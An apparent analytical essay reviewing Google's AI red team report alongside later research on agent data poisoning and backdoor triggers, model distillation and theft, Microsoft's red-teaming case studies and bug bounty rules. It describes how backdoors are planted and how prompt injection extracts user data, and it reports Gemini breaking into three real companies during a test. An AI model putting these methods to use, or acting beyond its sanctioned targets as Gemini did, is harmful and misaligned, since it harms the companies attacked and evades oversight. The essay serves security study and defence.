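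One trigger was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The team gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if it wrote the command at least once. The 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92.7% of requests, and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest agent succeeded on only 10.5%.

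The wording of the poisoned documents greatly affected how often the attack succeeded. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. With the folder-path trigger, the attack on the largest agent succeeded 3.2% of the time using imitated conversations and 92.7% using prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training more easily overwrites a habit of response than a belief about what a situation calls for. Prose is also harder to filter out because it has no distinctive format.

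Neither a scan of the model file nor ordinary testing would detect such poisoning. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and almost never wrote the command without the trigger. The paper therefore recommends checking an agent's commands before they run.

When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 short documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the rare trigger worked for only 1.4% of requests, though they tested this in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Roughly the same amount of poison that reliably made a raw model produce gibberish therefore rarely made a finished agent produce a working command, so there is no single number of documents that an attacker needs.

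It is also unclear how well backdoors and biases survive later training in models as large as today's leading ones, since neither Hu and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues trained a model larger than 4 billion parameters. Larger models kept more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' tests, but less of the bias in Graf and colleagues' tests. This may be because a fixed command tied to a trigger lasts better than a general preference.

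### Stealing a model

The report describes two ways to steal a model. In the first, a company sells access to a leading model, and an attacker sets up a website offering the same service. When a customer asks something new, the site passes the question to the company's model, returns the answer and stores both. If the question resembles an earlier one, the site can answer from its records. Customers supply the questions and may also pay to use the site. Once the attacker has enough pairs of questions and answers, they train their own model on them.

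The source linked to this scenario is *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), an academic project at Stanford that involved no proxy service and no customers. The team started with 175 hand-written examples and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more instructions with answers, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on these pairs for three hours, for less than $100. Five of the researchers compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times.

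Alpaca shows that imitation can be much cheaper than the report's scenario suggests, since the attacker needs neither a website nor customers. It is weaker evidence that a copy trained on enough pairs will "perform very similarly". Taori and colleagues tested only single exchanges and warned that their evaluation might be too small and narrow. Alpaca also made up facts more often than the model it imitated seemed to. Most of Alpaca's ability came from LLaMA, which Meta had already trained at far greater expense, and the 52,000 pairs mainly taught it to respond like an assistant.

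In the report's second scenario, an attacker steals a model using ordinary hacking methods. The attacker sends a phishing email to an engineer at a competitor, uses that engineer's access to reach a colleague on the machine learning team, and copies the model file to an outside server. The leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which Fabian and Crisp offer as a real case, does not fit this scenario. Meta had given the model to approved researchers and government organisations before a copy appeared on the forum 4chan, according to Fortune (2023), so nobody had to break into Meta's network to get it. The leak does show that a company can do little afterwards, because anyone could download the model and alter it.

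Imitation has since become the more prominent danger, and Google has reported attempts on its own models. In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), its Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. That is about twice the number of examples used to train Alpaca. Reasoning is more valuable to an imitator than a bare answer because it shows the steps a copy would have to learn. Google said it detected the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning.

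By September 2026, distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, had become a subject of dispute between governments. Three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Developers routinely distill their own models, for instance to make a small model that is cheap to run. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

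Distillation is a standard technique and is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing products, so the complaint is largely about permission. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

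## What lessons did Google draw, and how useful has the report been?

In a single page of lessons, Fabian and Crisp advise companies to pair security specialists with AI specialists and to expect some findings to have no simple fix. They also recommend locking down systems and models, using ordinary methods to detect many attacks, and layering defences against the rest. A red team, they add, should try each new technique on systems it has already tested, because it may uncover flaws that earlier tests missed. The lessons come from recent exercises that Fabian and Crisp do not describe, so readers have to judge the advice on other evidence.

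### Pairing specialists

In September 2025 researchers, nearly all at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams and cyber red teams should merge. They drew on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, while all the AI papers did. But none of the AI papers reported scanning a system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its conventional software. The counts cover only published papers, and companies may do much that they never publish. Google's AI and cyber red teams, for instance, were already working together in 2023.

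Some people think that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bug bounties. They worry that adopting cybersecurity practices would give a young field the wrong structure. The Carnegie Mellon researchers reply that attackers look for the easiest way in, whether it is an "AI problem" or a "software problem". They add that parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination.

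Microsoft's experience supports Google's lessons. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an operation that combined AI and security skills. Microsoft's team used prompts in a language with little training data to learn which internal functions a product had. It then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. In another operation, a team that tested only the model would have missed the flaw, which had nothing to do with AI. A video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and an attacker could upload a malicious file to reach the company's internal resources.

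Fabian and Crisp's reason for the pairing, that attacks on AI "quickly become complex", is less convincing. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as methods that compute gradients, and sometimes better. One model that accepted images and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the team wrote the same kind of instructions on a picture. Google has since moved towards this view. In March 2026 Fabian and Rosenblatt wrote that many attacks, including prompt injection, don't require a PhD, and that the most important asset is an attacker's mindset, which most red teams already have. A company without AI researchers can therefore start testing now and bring in specialists for the harder attacks.

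### Flaws without a simple fix

The warning that some findings have no simple fix has held up well, as Google's work on prompt injection shows. The Carnegie Mellon researchers go further, writing that a small code change often repairs an ordinary flaw, but more than a decade of research on adversarial examples has brought little progress. They compare these AI flaws to Spectre, a weakness in the design of modern processors, and to the insecure protocol that routes traffic across the internet. The industry copes with both by blocking known exploits, making attacks harder and adding layers of protection.

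For AI, they recommend designing products whose security does not depend on the model behaving correctly. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly advise anyone who feeds untrusted text to a language model to assume that it may produce any output, including private information from its input. Fabian and Crisp offer no such guidance. They warn that fixes may be hard to find, then turn to Google's long experience with AI.

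Sometimes one company fixes a flaw but others do not adopt the fix. The Carnegie Mellon researchers mention a method of extracting training data that Nasr and colleagues reported to OpenAI. OpenAI patched the flaw, but Google later released models that had it too. Fabian and Crisp's advice to retest old systems with new techniques would need to cover techniques that outsiders discover by testing a competitor's products.

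### Locking down and detecting

Locking down a system works best against an attacker who has to get into it. It would stop the student from fine-tuning an essay grader that the developers left open, and it makes a model file harder to steal. Fabian and Crisp recommend it particularly against backdoors and data poisoning, but it can't stop someone from poisoning text on public web pages or a paying customer from training a copy on the model's answers. It can still limit the damage when another defence fails. After Microsoft's team found the FFmpeg flaw, the product's developers updated the tool and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access.

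Google's layers of protection for Gemini closely follow the report's advice on detection, including by checking what goes into the model and what comes out. But this advice has aged the most, because detection is useful only if defenders have time to respond, and an attacker's AI agent may leave them none. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (2026), Fabian asks whether companies can detect attacks in near real time, whether their controls wait for a person to act, and whether defenders can tell an attacker's AI agent from the agents their own employees use. He and Crisp had no reason to raise the last question in 2023, because few employees used agents then.

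### What Google did with its six classes

Three months after the report came out, Google used the report's list of attacks and lessons from the AI Red Team's exercises to decide which AI flaws it would pay outsiders to find. In its bug bounty rules, Google (2023) merged backdoors and data poisoning into one category, "manipulating models", and kept the other four classes of attack. The table gives some of the rules.

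| Class of attack | Google would pay for | Google would not pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Instructions the victim can't see that change the victim's account or assets | Getting a product to produce forbidden or false content in one's own session |
| Training data extraction | Recovering sensitive information that is not public | Recovering public or harmless information |
| Model theft | Extracting the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Extracting them only approximately |

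These rules added a threshold for harm, which the report lacked. A backdoor, for example, counted only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. Several of the report's examples would probably have earned no reward if someone had tried them on a Google product. The student who tricks a grammar checker affects nobody else, the selfie in the celebrity gallery harms nobody, and the contact details that Carlini and colleagues recovered came from public web pages. The rules also left out the kind of theft that Google later reported against Gemini, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers, because the competitor gets an imitation and not the exact weights.

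Two years later Google set up a separate bounty for AI. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) wrote in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google had by then paid over $430,000 for AI-related flaws. That was a small part of its bounty spending, since all its programmes together had paid more than $12 million in 2022 alone. The $430,000 total doesn't show how many flaws people found, how serious they were or which of the six classes they belonged to.

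The new programme focused more on what an AI system does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists "rogue actions" (harmful actions by an AI system) first among the flaws that qualify. According to SecurityWeek, the highest base reward, $20,000, is for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Bonuses can raise a reward to $30,000. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and alignment issues are out of scope because Google wants users to report content problems through the products themselves. Presumably, a researcher can't claim a reward just for getting a model to obey a planted instruction, and must also show the harm that results.

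Kotsovinos and Flynn also announced SAIF 2.0, which extends Google's security framework to AI agents. Under its three principles, an agent must have clearly defined human controllers, its powers must be carefully limited, and people must be able to observe its actions and planning. Google also gave the framework's map of AI risks to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, for other companies to use.

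Fabian and Rosenblatt kept all six classes of attack in March 2026 but changed the emphasis. In 2023 Fabian and Crisp had described adversarial examples and some backdoors as producing "deterministic" output, the same each time. Fabian and Rosenblatt now stress that AI systems are probabilistic, and compare attacking them to social engineering, in which a con artist keeps trying until something works. A red team therefore learns little from one failed attempt. Microsoft's team uses automated tools partly to repeat attacks often enough to estimate how likely the system is to fail.

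By 2026, Fabian and Crisp's remark that a product can turn a harmless attack into a catastrophic one had also become a central point. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the "vast majority" of AI security issues appear only once a model is part of a product and can act. Prompt injection is now much more dangerous because an agent may read confidential documents and carry out a long business task in the same session. They give unlocking a user's front door as an example of what an agent can do.

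When Fabian urged red teams in August 2026 to build attacking agents, he also predicted that ransomware groups and criminals who sell access to networks would be the first attackers to adopt them, because they value speed and volume over precision. Hackers with a single valuable target have more to lose if an unpredictable agent gives them away. He also expects that within six to twelve months anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as the leading models were in August. But he concedes that there is little intelligence yet on what attackers are building.

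### Harm without an attacker

All six classes involve someone, inside or outside the company, who wants to do harm. They don't cover a model that causes harm without an attacker, as one of Google's models did in May 2026.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave Gemini a "capture the flag" exercise in which the model had to retrieve information from software run by a fictional company. The fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Gemini had internet access that Irregular had not meant to give it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies. It got into one by guessing passwords, and into the other two by using login credentials it found in a public repository. Google says Gemini stopped each time it realised the company was real.

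Google told reporters that the break-ins caused no damage and that it did not consider them a case of misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). That view has some basis, because Gemini was doing what its testers had asked but misidentified the target, so the harm was partly prompted. But nobody had attacked Gemini or planted instructions for it, so a red team working through the report's six classes of attack would have had no scenario like this one to test. Google's rules prohibit its human red teamers from doing what Gemini did, since they may attack only systems that Alphabet owns and manages.

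The report's general lessons apply to this incident better than its list of attacks does. The incident began with a testing environment that Irregular had failed to lock down. Gemini got in through weak passwords and exposed credentials. A month before the news broke, Fabian had named both among the everyday weaknesses that agents are good at finding. Two of the SAIF 2.0 principles also apply, because Gemini's powers were not limited as its testers intended, and Google seems to have been slow to find out what Gemini had done.

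Irregular says it notified the AI companies concerned in late July, about two months after the break-ins. Google informed the three hacked companies but made no public announcement until The Wall Street Journal reported the story on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Google had thought the incident did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents of their own.

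Microsoft's classification of failures is broader than Google's. For each failure, Bullwinkel and colleagues record the system, the person involved, the technique, the weakness and the impact, without assuming that the person means harm. One of their case studies examines how a chatbot responds to a user in distress. In another, the team gave an image generator prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss" 50 times each and recorded the gender of the people it drew. But each failure in this scheme still begins with a person using the system. The Carnegie Mellon researchers come closer to the Gemini case when they discuss misaligned agents, where the software itself becomes the adversary. They suggest that security teams could draw on their existing planning for malicious insiders.

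### Judging the report from outside

In 2023, the trade press mostly repeated what Google had written, sometimes with quotations from Fabian, and did little to check it. Researchers have since published general standards for red teaming. These standards were not written about Google's report, which was never meant to be a full account of a test, but they help show what kind of document it is.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red teaming exercises, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and DeepMind's Gopher. The organisers of three published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found, and one of these, Anthropic, released a dataset of 38,961 attacks. Google's report would belong with the other three, although not publishing such examples was evidently common at the time.

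Feffer and colleagues also drew up a list of questions for anyone running an exercise. Before it starts, the organisers should settle which version of the system they are testing, what threat they are considering and what would count as success. Afterwards they should record what the exercise cost, what it found and who is responsible for fixing the problems. Fabian and Crisp explain the threats well and say what kinds of expertise a team needs. They answer almost none of the other questions, because they describe a programme rather than a particular exercise.

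Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teaming comes close to "security theater" when companies and officials present it as an answer to every risk. Fabian and Crisp avoid that mistake by calling it only one of several tools that a company needs.

In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a paper from the research institute Data & Society, Friedler, Singh and colleagues say that red teaming works when the flaws it looks for are well defined, when it is part of a broader assessment, when the organisation has committed resources to fixing what it finds, and when outsiders have access to the system and learn the results. Google's programme does well on the first two conditions, because its exercises pursue specific goals and the company tests its products in many other ways. The only evidence that Google has committed resources to fixes is its own word. The programme fails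 the last condition, because Google's own staff run the exercises and the findings stay inside the company.

That failure matters less if the purpose is to find and repair flaws, which a company can do without the public accountability that concerns Friedler and colleagues. But they also warn that a closed team needs members far enough from the product to notice what its builders would miss. Google partly addresses this concern by keeping the AI Red Team separate from the engineers who build its products.

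In August 2023, a month after the report, Google was one of eight organisations that provided models for a public red teaming event at DEF CON. More than 2,200 people took part, and judges accepted about half of their submissions as showing a real vulnerability. In over a thousand submissions, participants got a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. But the organisers had set the 21 challenges in advance, so the event could not reveal unexpected kinds of failure, and some participants felt that it was not really red teaming.

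Microsoft's paper is the closest comparison. By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons and five case studies from this work. Many of the lessons overlap with Google's, such as testing whole systems and expecting the work never to be finished. The case studies make the paper more useful than Google's report, because a reader can follow how the team found the FFmpeg flaw, what an attacker could have done with it and how Microsoft fixed it, and can then look for the same mistake elsewhere. Microsoft also publicly released PyRIT, the software its team uses to automate attacks.

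The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because Microsoft had set up its team in 2018 and published its report 18 months after Google did. Google also had reasons to say little. A detailed account of a flaw can help attackers, especially if the flaw has no fix and other companies' products share it. Feffer and colleagues found that some organisers had withheld results they considered too sensitive to publish without a process for responsible disclosure. Fabian and Crisp were also writing an introduction for organisations that had never tested an AI system, and invented examples such as the essay grader work well for that purpose.

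These reasons do not justify withholding everything. Microsoft described the five systems in its case studies only by type, such as "text-to-image generator", and its FFmpeg example concerned a flaw it had already repaired. Google could have done the same, or at least given the number of exercises and findings, without helping an attacker. The need for an introduction also does not explain why Fabian and Rosenblatt, writing for the same kind of reader more than a year after Microsoft's paper, described no real exercises.
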